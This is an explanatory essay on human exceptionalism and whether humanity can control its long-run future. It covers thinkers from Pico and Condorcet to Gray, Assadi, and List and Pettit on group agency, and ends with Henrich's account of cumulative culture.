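# Human exceptionalism and whether humanity controls its own future

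## The claim and where it came from

Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ from every other species in a way that matters for what they can do or for what others owe them. Its defenders have pointed to the soul, language, moral judgement and reason. The version most relevant to the future holds that humans can decide what becomes of their species because they are so much more intelligent than other animals.

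*The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, a recent paper in the *Journal of Big History*, argues that humanity can survive and thrive indefinitely if it reshapes its social systems and psychology to fit the direction in which evolution has been heading. According to the paper, people have to do this deliberately because natural selection won't do it unaided. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly says that humanity's survival is a choice. On the other side, Guive Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* points out that nobody chose some of the most important changes in history, such as the rise of farming, and attributes them to competition.

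The claim is easier to test as an argument with separate steps. It seems to need four premises:

1. Humans have a kind of intelligence that no other species has.
2. That intelligence gives them power over their surroundings.
3. Humanity can use this power as a body, for ends it has chosen.
4. Power used in this way is enough to settle the long-run future.

If all four premises hold, humanity can decide its own future. Dams, vaccines and cities are decent evidence that humans have unusual power over their surroundings, though how much of that power comes from the cleverness of individuals is less obvious than it looks. The third premise is harder to defend, because the power is divided among billions of people who want different things. The political philosopher John Gray denies that humanity can act at all, but one can doubt the premise without going that far, because even people who want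 the same thing often fail to get it.

One such failure is usually called a collective action problem, in which each party does best by taking an action that leaves all of them worse off when everyone takes it. Suppose ten boats share a fishery. An extra day at sea earns a boat 3 units, but the damage to the fish stock lowers every boat's earnings, including its own, by 1 unit. Each crew therefore gains 2 by going out, whatever the others do. If all ten go, each earns 3 and loses 10, so each ends up 7 worse off than if everyone had stayed in port. More intelligence doesn't obviously help, since each crew has already worked out its own best move correctly.

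The fourth premise could fail even for a united humanity, if some danger were too large to stop or if the side effects of a plan were too hard to foresee. Irreversible outcomes matter most for this premise. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse that left survivors but from which civilisation never recovered. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a podcast interview with a historian of ideas, gives the two definitions behind this usage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. Ord writes more simply of risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. If humans died out and another intelligent species from Earth took their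 place and flourished, that would seem to count as a catastrophe under Ord's definition but might not under Bostrom's.

### Different, exempt, or in charge

The claim that humans are exceptional can mean at least three things. It can mean only that humans differ from other species. A stronger version, called human exemptionalism, holds that culture and technology free human societies from the natural limits that bind other species. A third version holds that humans can choose a future and bring it about. There is plenty of evidence that humans are different, but it is not by itself evidence for the other two claims.

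In a 1978 article, published in Portuguese as *Sociologia ambiental* (2021), the American sociologists William Catton and Riley Dunlap gave an example that challenges the idea that humans are exempt from ecological limits. The United States was then spending $36 billion a year on imported oil and recovering part of the cost by exporting $23 billion of farm products. Growing them caused enormous soil erosion. No other animal drills for oil or trades grain for it, but the United States still depended on oil and soil, and Catton and Dunlap expected large social changes if either ran out. American oil imports later fell, once drillers learned to extract oil from shale. This is evidence of human ingenuity, but shale oil is also finite.

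The example for mastery comes from Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator. *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880) describes producers in a market economy as having lost control of their own social relations. No manufacturer knows how much of his product is coming onto the market or whether anyone will want it. Competition forces each one to keep improving his machines or go out of business, output grows faster than the market for it, and a crash follows. Factories and credit are distinctively human, yet nobody in this account wants the crash. A reader can reject Engels's wider theory and still accept this part of it, since slumps do happen in economies full of intelligent people.

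### From Pico to Huxley

The idea that humans make themselves is older than the idea that they make the future. In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote a speech later known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*. In it God tells Adam that, unlike every other creature, he has no fixed nature and may choose to sink to the level of the beasts or rise towards the divine. This is a very strong statement of human difference, but Pico was describing a freedom that God gives to each person's soul, and he had no plan for directing the species as a whole.

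For a long time such a programme would have made little sense. Thomas Moynihan, a historian whose work Hear This Idea summarises, argues that through most of Western history people assumed the universe could not lose what was valuable in it, whatever humans did. Aristotle supposed that each art and science had reached its peak and perished infinitely many times. Christian writers trusted in a good creator. They expected the world to end, but Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. God brings about an apocalypse for a reason, and conscious life usually continues elsewhere, whereas extinction would be a meaningless accident, after which the rest of the universe would carry on. People who expected an apocalypse had little reason to think that the fate of the species depended on them. As late as 1733, Alexander Pope compared humanity to a lamb before slaughter, ignorant of what was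 coming and unable to affect it.

Moynihan dates the change to the eighteenth century. Naturalists had resisted the idea that any species could go extinct. John Ray, for example, preferred to believe that creatures known only from fossils were still alive in some unexplored region. Once fossil evidence overcame that resistance, human extinction became thinkable. Around the same time, secular moralists began to suspect that humanity itself, more than God or fate, would determine its future. According to Moynihan, people who recognized that the species might end early also saw that it might be able to influence whether it did. Lord Byron wondered whether people might one day use steam power to tear up rocks and hurl them at an approaching comet.

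The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the best-known version of the hopeful half of this claim. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from the revolutionary government. It divides history into ten stages, the last of them in the future, when Condorcet expected inequality between and within nations to shrink and human beings themselves to improve, with no limit except the lifespan of the planet. He also thought that no power could any longer halt this progress. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about choice, because if nobody can stop the improvement, nobody is really choosing it, and the good outcome depends on the process happening to run in the right direction.

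Engels thought the difficulty was temporary, because the compulsory laws of competition governed people only as long as production had no common plan. In a passage that the *Socialist Standard* reprinted in June 1924, he wrote that once society organised production deliberately, humans would at last leave "mere animal conditions of existence" and become conscious lords of nature, because they had become masters of their own social organisation. He called this the ascent (other translations have "leap") from the kingdom of necessity to the kingdom of freedom. In terms of the four premises, Engels accepts that humanity has the power but denies that it can yet use it collectively. He makes mastery of nature depend on mastery of society, which is a more careful position than the usual boast about human cleverness. But this position has its own problem, because Engels also held that the final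 causes of social change lie in how people produce and exchange things, not in anyone's insight into truth or justice, so economic forces would themselves bring about the ascent to freedom.

Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, brought the idea into evolutionary theory. His essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) compares man to someone suddenly appointed "managing director" of the business of evolution, without being asked whether he wanted the job and without proper preparation. Huxley writes that man can't refuse the job and is in fact determining the future direction of evolution on Earth, whether or not he knows what he is doing. Later in the essay, he makes the bolder claim that the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity".

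Huxley gives little argument for moving from the claim that humans affect the course of evolution to the claim that they can direct it. A species can change the course of evolution without noticing, and so without deciding what the change will be. The essay is also vague about who would do the managing. Huxley wanted a "concerted policy" on population that put the quality of people above their quantity, and he was a long-standing supporter of eugenics, so a choice by "humanity" would in practice have meant some people choosing for others.

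### Three ways of picturing the future

The economist Robert Heilbroner fitted this history into a larger scheme, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reports and calls a bold thesis. According to Heilbroner, people's expectations about the worldly future have gone through exactly three phases since the species appeared:

- In all of prehistory and most of history, people with very few exceptions expected the material, technical and economic conditions of life to stay as they were. Rulers dreamed of triumph and feared ruin, but Heilbroner found no sign in their records that they imagined any change in how the mass of people lived, or even in how they themselves lived.
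- From about the start of the eighteenth century until the second half of the twentieth, people in the industrialised world came to believe that science and reason could bring the forces of nature under control, and the future looked inviting.
- Since roughly the Second World War, with some overlap, the picture has been mixed. The future still holds promise, but it also looks dangerous, and impersonal forces seem to dominate it.

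During the long first phase, people may have expected no change simply because they had never seen any. Bostrom notes that for most of history, technology advanced so slowly that nobody could have detected the advance without comparing conditions across long periods, and until recently nobody had the written histories or dated excavations to do that.

The scheme fits the writers above reasonably well. Pico, who speaks only of the soul, belongs to the first phase, and Condorcet belongs to the second. Engels is harder to place, because his account of capitalism is full of impersonal forces decades before Heilbroner's third phase begins, but his confidence that people will master them belongs to the second. More importantly, Heilbroner was describing beliefs. People in 1850 may have felt more in control of the future than people in 1950 without having any more control, and a loss of confidence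 after two world wars and the atomic bomb is not in itself evidence that anyone had been in control before.

### Catton and Dunlap's paradigms

By the 1970s the confident view was so common in some fields that people held it without stating it. Catton and Dunlap, then both at Washington State University, thought this was true of their own field, sociology. Émile Durkheim, one of its founders, had taught that social facts need social explanations, and later sociologists took this as a reason to ignore soil, climate and energy altogether. In *Promoting a Paradigm Change* (2008), Dunlap recalls that the energy crisis of 1973–74 seemed to confirm the warnings in *The Limits to Growth*, a widely read 1972 book about growth in a finite world.

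In their 1978 article they named the outlook the "Human Exceptionalism Paradigm". "Paradigm" was Thomas Kuhn's word from the history of science, and they used it loosely, for background assumptions that rival theories share. Catton and Dunlap listed four:

1. Humans are unique among the Earth's creatures because they have culture.
2. Culture can vary almost without limit and can change much faster than biological traits.
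3. Many differences between people are therefore social in origin, and society can alter them or remove them where they are inconvenient.
4. Because culture accumulates, progress can continue without limit, and all social problems are in the end soluble.

The last assumption introduces most of the optimism, and the others don't support it. A society can add to its knowledge every year and still run short of something that knowledge can't replace. Catton and Dunlap could show that prominent colleagues reasoned this way. Amos Hawley, for example, had written in 1975 that there were "no known limits to the improvement of technology". Catton and Dunlap proposed instead a "New Environmental Paradigm", which held that humans are one of many interdependent species, that deliberate actions have unintended consequences through the web of nature, and that a finite world puts strong physical and biological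 limits on economic growth and social progress.

A year later, in *Environmental Sociology*, Dunlap and Catton (1979) replaced "exceptionalism" with "exemptionalism", which two colleagues, Allan Schnaiberg and Stan Albrecht, had suggested. They explained that the new term was more accurate because environmental sociologists accepted that *Homo sapiens* is an exceptional species, but denied that its culture, technology, language and elaborate social organisation exempt it from ecological principles and constraints.

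The phrase "masters of their destiny" comes from their later work and has a different target. *Exploring Deep Subjectivity in Sociology and Organizational Studies* (Jermier, 2008) describes how they revised the argument in 1980 to separate the outlook of Western society at large, which they called the "Dominant Western Worldview", from sociology's own variant. According to Dunlap's slides for a later talk, the worldview's assumption about causes is that people are masters of their destiny, and that they can choose their goals and learn to do whatever is necessary to achieve them. The matching assumption in sociology's Human Exemptionalism Paradigm is that social and cultural factors, including technology, are the major determinants of human affairs.

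Someone can believe that humans are exempt from natural limits and still deny that they control their future. A sociologist, for example, could think that nature places no serious limit on modern societies, but that class, custom and institutions push people into futures they never chose. Belief in exemption and belief in mastery both leave out the natural world, but they can differ completely on whether anyone is in control.

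These lists come from critics. Catton and Dunlap were reconstructing what other people took for granted, and the sociologist Frederick Buttel disputed their contrast between the two paradigms almost immediately. Their wording for the Western worldview is a useful label for the strongest form of the claim, but weak evidence that many people ever held it in that form. Huxley's remark that the species can transcend itself if it wishes is better evidence, because he was speaking for himself. Dunlap reports that open exemptionalism has since become rare in mainstream sociology, but he sees a resurgence outside the discipline. One of his examples is the *Ecomodernist Manifesto*, which he describes as "touting human control in the Anthropocene era".

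## What it would mean for humanity to control its future

"Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the period in which humans have become a major force in the Earth's climate and geology. People can have an enormous effect on the planet without controlling it, because they can push it in a direction that nobody chose.

Humanity controls its future, in the sense that matters here, if long-run outcomes match what people would choose and would have been different had people chosen differently. The second condition rules out luck. Someone who falls asleep on a train may wake up in the town she would have chosen, but the train would have gone there whatever she chose. Humanity would be in much the same position if, as Condorcet believed, no power could halt its progress.

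Power, the ability to produce large effects, can grow while control shrinks. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion. The fallout caused many deaths (accounts differ on how many) and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

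Influence means making a difference to an outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. Antibiotic resistance shows how influence differs from control. A course of antibiotics kills the susceptible bacteria and spares any that carry a protective gene. The survivors multiply, and after enough courses in enough patients and farm animals the drug stops working. People cause this without aiming at it, even though it was foreseen. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Humanity therefore has power over bacteria and a huge influence on their evolution, but little control over the result. It has some control because, although any use of antibiotics would have bred some resistance, how quickly resistance developed depended on how freely people used them.

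Vanderbilt University's *Unnatural Selection* (2016) argues that people should feel responsible even for collective actions taken with the best intentions, since the effects of human intellect and collective power are often most dangerous when people are at their best. A doctor who prescribes penicillin for a child's pneumonia has done nothing wrong, but doctors as a profession might still owe something to future patients who will need a drug that works. If so, people can be responsible for an outcome that none of them controls, and the fact that humanity caused something does not show that humanity controls it.

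### Destroying and steering

Nuclear weapons do not show that humanity controls its future, because a single actor may be enough to destroy something, while controlling what happens usually requires many actors to agree and keep agreeing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that North Korea's political influence is far out of proportion to its economy, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of the world's output might have real leverage over a coalition with the other 95 per cent. But such leverage does not let North Korea decide what the Korean peninsula will look like in a century.

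It is harder for humanity to control its future partly because sovereign states have no good way to bind themselves to their agreements. Two companies can sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but no court can reliably enforce an agreement between two nuclear powers. Each has to worry that the other will break a promise once keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Small risks add up quickly across many states and decades. Suppose ten states agree to limit a dangerous technology, and each has a 5 per cent chance per decade of pulling out, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are still in after one decade is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. After five decades it is about 8 per cent. Now suppose that any one of the ten could cause a catastrophe by itself, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of doing so. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent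 after one decade and 39 per cent after five. Adding more states makes both problems worse. These numbers are only an illustration, because real states watch and respond to each other, a treaty can often survive a defector, and most actors who could do terrible damage couldn't end the species.

This complicates Ord's remark that survival is a choice. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each can choose not to start a war. Humanity avoids nuclear war only if all nine keep making that choice, so survival itself requires many actors to agree.

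### What people would have chosen

Large changes come from many decisions at once, so it is often hard to tell whether anyone chose the outcome. Assadi's test is to take the actors who were dominant before some competitive process began and ask how the world would differ if they had been able to choose its course deliberately. If the difference is large and lasting, and competition has taken the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future. Such a future is not necessarily bad.

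The test has to allow for compromise, because dominant actors want different things and no future could fully satisfy all of them. Assadi therefore counts a future as chosen if it falls within their "bargaining range", roughly the set of deals that each side prefers to no deal. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units. The first would win a war with 60 per cent probability, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any peaceful split that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. A split of 62 to 38 might disappoint both governments, but they would still have chosen it. War would fall outside the range, because both states would prefer such a split.

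A society can control its future in this sense without anyone planning everything. It can set up markets or elections on purpose, because it expects competition between firms or politicians to produce results it wants, and Assadi treats that as compatible with a chosen future. Engels thought that people would control their social relations only once production followed a common plan. On Assadi's test, a society might have control without such a plan if it understood its markets and could change their rules.

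The test is awkward because it requires guessing what people long dead would have wanted if they'd had options they never imagined. It also covers only dominant actors, so a future that a few emperors had designed for everyone else would pass. And competition could happen to produce the future everyone would have chosen. That wouldn't be an evolutionary future, but nobody would have controlled it either.

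Assadi adds in a footnote that choosing the future would take a great deal of knowledge about the long-run consequences of different actions, and he leaves open whether humanity can get that knowledge. This matters a lot because his paper is mostly about coordination, and governments that coordinated perfectly would still not get the future they chose if their policy had disastrous side effects they didn't foresee.

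### Foresight, concern and coordination

Knowledge is more central to *On the emergence of history's reins* (2024), an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas also titled "The Choice Transition". They observe that the modern world, with its nuclear weapons and climate change, doesn't seem especially close to what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. Earlier people created some of what shapes it, such as laws and political institutions that are now hard to change. Other forces emerge without anyone choosing them. For example, many people want to eat meat, and markets turn that preference into factory farms that many people find repugnant.

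The Choice Transition is their name for a shift to a world in which deliberate steering governs which new forces emerge and how much influence they get. They expect it to happen if an agent or coalition with sufficient power meets three conditions:

1. It has enough foresight to understand new forces and shape them as they appear.
2. It cares significantly about long-term consequences.
3. It can coordinate well enough to carry out what it thinks would be good.

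According to Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, people today have some foresight, some concern for the long run and some ability to coordinate, but the world falls far short on all three. Antibiotic resistance shows why each condition matters separately. Fleming foresaw the problem in 1945, and many doctors since then have cared about future patients. Coordination was much weaker, because each prescription helps the patient who receives it and adds very little to the resistance that everyone will face.

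The phrase "with sufficient power" adds a fourth condition, which suggests that the other three are not jointly sufficient. A society without rockets could see a comet coming, care about its descendants, agree on what to do and still die. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accept that the transition wouldn't bring omnipotence. They even think that a pre-industrial civilisation with a robust enough ideology might in principle have made the transition while still vulnerable to natural forces. Their conditions are therefore closer to being sufficient for control over social forces than for control over the whole future.

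Another difficulty is that control may not last. A coalition could meet every condition for fifty years and then split, or its own bureaucracy could gradually develop different goals. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas address this by making durability part of the transition itself. The steering force must be able to keep its position, and it must have some understanding and control of the forces that grow out of it. That seems right, but it makes the foresight condition very demanding, since rulers have generally found it harder to predict what their own institutions would become than to see a foreign army coming.

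The conditions also leave open who would make the choice. The transition doesn't require a single chooser, so it doesn't require what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Many people with different aims could bring it about if they were good enough at spotting and preventing outcomes that none of them wanted. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate might qualify. An immortal dictator might also qualify, though it would be odd to say that humanity controlled its future if one person made the choice.

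### Accident and inevitability

Historians often argue about whether some event had to happen. This is an argument about contingency, the degree to which an outcome could easily have gone another way, and winning it doesn't settle whether anyone was in control. Contingency and intention can come apart in either direction:

| | People intended the result | People did not intend the result |
|---|---|---|
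| **It could easily have gone otherwise** | The United States Constitution | The First World War |
| **It would probably have happened anyway** | The electric light bulb | The spread of farming |

The US Constitution was deliberately designed, and much of its structure is still in place, but its ratification was close. Massachusetts ratified it in 1788 by 187 votes to 168, and Virginia by 89 to 79. Assadi cites lasting constitutions as evidence that contingent decisions can shape later history, and quotes John Adams, who expected in 1787 that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years.

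The First World War may have been just as avoidable, although historians disagree. Assadi suggests that the German, Russian and Austrian leaders expected a limited war, like the Franco-Prussian War, and might have held back if they had foreseen a total one. Their choices led to a war that hardly any of them wanted.

Thomas Edison intended to make a practical light bulb, but Joseph Swan was demonstrating his own in England at about the same time, so electric light would almost certainly have arrived without Edison. Farming probably didn't depend on any one person or group either, since it arose independently in several parts of the world. No one set out to make the whole species adopt it.

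Of the four, only the Constitution is much evidence of control, and even there the framers didn't foresee a good deal of what followed. Inevitability and accident both count against control. If farming was bound to spread, no choice open to people would have stopped it. If the war came from a string of misjudgements, it could have been avoided, but what happened depended on errors and not on what anyone wanted. A historian who proves that 1914 could have gone differently therefore hasn't shown that anyone controlled what happened.

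A controlled outcome can look inevitable. A good pilot lands at the right airport in almost any wind, so someone who studied only the effects of wind might conclude that the plane was bound to end up there. To tell whether the pilot was in control, we can ask whether the plane would have landed elsewhere if the pilot had wanted it to. If people control an outcome, it should depend heavily on what they want and very little on chance.

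If Edison had given up on the light bulb, not much would have changed, but it might never have been invented if nobody had wanted electric light. Whether people controlled its arrival therefore depends on whether "people" means Edison or everyone collectively, and it isn't obvious that everyone collectively can make a choice.

### Gray's whales and gorillas

*Straw Dogs* (Gray, 2002) argues that the belief that our species can master its destiny is "faith, not science" (quoted in Goodreads, *Straw Dogs Quotes*). Gray notes that nobody speaks of a time when whales or gorillas will be masters of their destinies, and asks why people say it of humans. He rejects the belief that humans are radically different from other animals, which he traces from Plato and Christianity through to liberalism and Marxism.

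In an extract that de Bivort (2010) replied to on a mailing list, Gray responds to the biologist E. O. Wilson, who predicted that genetic engineering would let the human species decide what to do about its own heredity. Gray argues that the idea of humanity taking charge of its destiny makes sense only if the species has consciousness and purpose. He says Darwin discovered that species are only "currents in the drift of genes", so the human species can't take charge of anything.

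Gray accepts that humans have power. He thinks science could remodel human nature within a century, but expects this to happen haphazardly, through struggles between big business, organised crime and hidden parts of government. In *Prophet of gloom*, King notes that Gray had long accepted scientific progress as a fact but called human progress a myth. This is close to the distinction between power and control. In Gray's view, knowledge accumulates, but there is no "humanity" to use it, only individual humans with conflicting needs and illusions.

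Gray's comparison with whales is weaker than it looks. Whales don't keep written records, sign treaties or run vaccination campaigns, so there is at least some reason to ask whether humans can master their destiny without asking the same about whales. These differences don't prove that humans can, but they mean Gray can't settle the matter by pointing out that humans are animals too.

The argument about consciousness and purpose also has a gap. A town can decide to build a flood wall, raise the money and build it without being conscious. It needs a council, a budget and some way of settling disagreements. Gray is right that a species, considered as a biological population, has none of these, but that doesn't mean its members can't create them. De Bivort similarly replies that humans managing their own evolution would be a radical break with all earlier evolution, but not therefore impossible.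 This is fair, though he still has to show how it could be done.

Humanist critics have mostly objected to other parts of the book. In her Logos review, *Straw Dogs by John Gray*, Diana Judd complains that Gray constantly appeals to Darwin and genetics while disparaging science. That is a real inconsistency, but someone who thinks highly of science could make Gray's argument about species. Ian Hargreaves, in New Humanist, calls the book an "illustrated act of insistence" and adds that even if humanity is doomed, people should go on working for peace, birth control and cleaner technology. Gray could agree with much of this, since people can have good reasons to act even if nobody is directing humanity as a whole.

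Gray holds that free will is an illusion because no inner person directs our behaviour. A longer essay in New Humanist replies that Jean-Paul Sartre also denied that there was an actor behind our actions, yet became the best-known philosopher of freedom. For Sartre, people usually act without any "I" in command, but they can also reflect on what they are doing, and then they have to choose whether to carry on. A determined sceptic will say that the reflection has causes too. Even if Sartre is right, the reply is about individuals, and eight billion people who were each perfectly free could still end up in a future that none of them wanted. But the reply suggests that groups might also be able to choose without an inner self, provided they have some way of reviewing what they are doing and changing course.

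### How a group makes up its mind

A group agent is a group organised so that it can form aims and beliefs and act on them as a unit. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of such groups, most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They count companies, governments, political parties, churches and universities as group agents. On their view, a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, so there is no mysterious group mind. The group is an agent because it does what agents do. For example, a company that closes its diesel plant because it believes demand for diesel engines will fall and wants to stay in business is acting on its beliefs and aims. Gray's argument seems not to account for this kind of purpose.

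Deriving a group's opinion from its members' opinions is harder than it sounds. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) shows this with a problem that legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Three voters deciding whether to sign a treaty might all accept that they should sign if, and only if, the threat is serious and the treaty would work.

| | The threat is serious | The treaty would work | We should sign |
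|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each voter's are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Anna and Ben form a majority that believes in the threat, and Anna and Clara form a majority that believes in the treaty, but only Anna believes in both. If the group votes on the reasons and follows them to their conclusion, it signs. If it votes directly on whether to sign, it refuses, despite holding two beliefs that together imply it should sign. The voters' opinions are the same under both procedures, so whoever chooses the procedure determines the outcome.

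In List and Pettit's second example, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each premise. If the group acted on the premises its majority accepts, it would make a sacrifice that every member opposes, even though the members aren't competing with each other.

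A cleverer voting rule won't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee complete and logically consistent group judgements while meeting three modest conditions: it should work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, count the members equally, and settle each proposition only by the votes on it, in the same way for every proposition. In the treaty case, "the threat is serious", "the treaty would work" and "we should not sign" each have two votes out of three, so under any rule that meets the conditions, the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the group would then be saying that the threat isn't serious, that the treaty wouldn't work, and that it should sign anyway.

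Groups get around this by giving up one of the conditions. They can let the votes on the reasons settle the decision, or leave it to one person. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that majority voting also works if, roughly, the members can be lined up so that on every question the ones who say yes are all at one end. Anna, Ben and Clara can't line up this way, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and so would have to be at an end, and a line has only two ends.

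The dilemma therefore shows that a group can't always follow its members on every question and also be consistent, not that group agents are impossible. This becomes more of a problem over long periods, because new decisions have to fit with old ones. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and has to decide in September whether to cut everything else. Anyone steering the long-run future would face the same difficulty over centuries, with different voters each time.

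Humanity isn't currently a group agent. It has no procedure for forming a view about which threats are serious, and most United Nations General Assembly resolutions aren't binding. List and Pettit's account is compatible with humanity becoming a group agent in the future.

Humanity might not need a single will to control its future, if control can be something looser. Pettit (2013) says in *Democratic control* that people control a state if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. This influence has to be individualised (each person has a share in it), unconditioned (roughly, it doesn't depend on the goodwill of those in power) and effective. "Acceptable" is a lower bar than "preferred", and it has something in common with Assadi's bargaining range. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016) also offers a formal theory of popular control, in response to critics who gave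 up on the idea of popular rule because of voting paradoxes. Pettit's conditions would still be very hard to meet for the whole world, because most people have almost no influence over what the most powerful states and companies do.

### Who decides when "humanity" decides

This inequality is the basis for another objection to talk of "humanity". Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, criticise the standard story of the Anthropocene, in which the human species rises to power over the rest of the Earth system. In this story, humans burn fossil fuels because of abilities they evolved, above all the ability to handle fire. Malm and Hornborg reply that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going, and that assuming otherwise is bad analysis and an obstacle to action.

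The point about explanation seems right, because every human society has used fire but only some have built economies on coal. Fire can explain why a coal economy was possible, but not why particular people built one in a particular place. A later article, *Delusions about the human in the Anthropocene*, notes that humanity as a whole is blamed for the Anthropocene even though the usual marker for its start, James Watt's steam engine, points to the industrialisation of Europe.

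Not everyone who uses the larger category makes this mistake. The legal scholar Jedediah Purdy, answering Malm and other critics, denies that the term "Anthropocene" implies hubris. In *Climate and Capital*, Chakrabarty (2014) writes that humans now "unintentionally straddle" the histories of the Earth system, life and industrial civilisation, which move at very different speeds. A reviewer in the book symposium that includes his *Author's Response* reports that Chakrabarty thinks asking how to distribute responsibility moves too quickly to a human frame and doesn't deal seriously with the planet. Still, anyone asking whether humanity is in control also has to ask which humans are. If a few hundred people made all the important decisions about energy, coordination might be easier, but they, rather than humanity, would have control.

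Even the people who made the decisions may not have controlled the outcome. British mill owners chose to install coal-powered steam engines, and few other people had a say, but the owners didn't choose a warmer planet. Today's energy companies and governments know about the warming, so they bear more responsibility for it than the mill owners did, but none of them could stop it alone.

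## Whether intelligence explains human dominance

The case that humanity controls its own future starts from two premises, that humans have a kind of intelligence no other species has and that it gives them power over their surroundings. People usually picture this power as coming from individual intelligence, with a clever animal working out a tool or a plan that lets it beat stronger or faster rivals. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes the popular view that humans succeeded through "raw intelligence". The same view lies behind the remark, common in debates about artificial intelligence, that the fate of gorillas depends on humans because humans are smarter.

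The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that humans became dominant through cumulative culture rather than individual intelligence, though he agrees that human minds are unusual. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and technique that people build up over generations by learning from others, until it goes beyond what one person could invent.

### Explorers who starved

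*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) begins with an American expedition to the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854. The 27 men in Lieutenant Isaac Strain's party were experienced frontiersmen, but they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon couldn't find food. When their fishhook broke, they failed to make another, or the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used routinely. They poisoned themselves with toxic plants and a deadly toad. Palm nuts kept most of them alive, although the acid in the nuts dissolved their teeth. Six men died, and a British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the rest.

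An Australian case comes closer to having a control. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of supplies at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived partly on fish and on flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, apparently without preparing it properly, and wasted away. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

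These stories are good evidence that intelligence and a strong motive can't replace local knowledge within a few months. They are weaker evidence about what clever newcomers could learn if they had enough food to survive their mistakes. The first people to settle Panama must have learned to survive in the forest, though they probably brought useful knowledge from similar places nearby. Henrich also thinks that small-brained monkeys from elsewhere would outlast humans in the Darien, which is plausible but untested.

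Ord (2020) already accepts much of this. In *The Precipice*, he attributes humanity's early success to intelligence, creativity and language, much as the popular view does, but he adds that one human alone in the wilderness would be nothing exceptional, and that "it is not a human that is remarkable, but humanity". People cooperated with dozens of others in their band, and because they learned from their ancestors, they were in effect cooperating with tens of thousands more across the generations. Ord says that if each generation had started from nothing, people could not have made even a crude iron shovel.

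This sentence of Ord's supports the premise about power more than the premise that humanity can use its power collectively. Like a great library, humanity could be remarkable for holding far more knowledge than any one person has, and still have no way to make decisions.

### How skill builds up

Henrich's mechanism works roughly like this:

1. Children copy what the people around them do, including steps whose purpose they can't see, and they often trust this over their own experience.
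2. They are selective about whom they copy. They favour people who seem skilled, successful or prestigious, and they tend to go along with the majority.
3. The copies vary. Someone makes a mistake, gets lucky, or combines two techniques that were already around, and occasionally the result is better.
4. Better techniques attract more copying, so the next generation starts with a better stock.
5. Large, well-connected populations improve faster and can sustain more complex skills, because more people are making changes and each learner has more people to learn from.

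Henrich argues that culture also changed human bodies over a very long time. Once people cooked their food, they could manage with weaker jaws and shorter colons. A growing stock of know-how favoured brains that were better at learning and storing it, so on this account large brains result partly from culture.

Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, describes a model from the book that pits geniuses against sociable people. Say that a genius has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up with a certain invention in a lifetime, and a sociable person only 1 in 1,000. Each genius has one friend to learn from and each sociable person has ten. Anyone with a friend who knows the invention has an even chance of picking it up from that friend. Let *p* be the chance of inventing it alone, *n* the number of friends, and *x* the share of people who know it once that share has settled down. Then:

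*x* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*/2)ⁿ

The value of *x* is about 18 per cent for the geniuses and 99.9 per cent for the sociable people, even though the sociable people are a hundred times worse at inventing.

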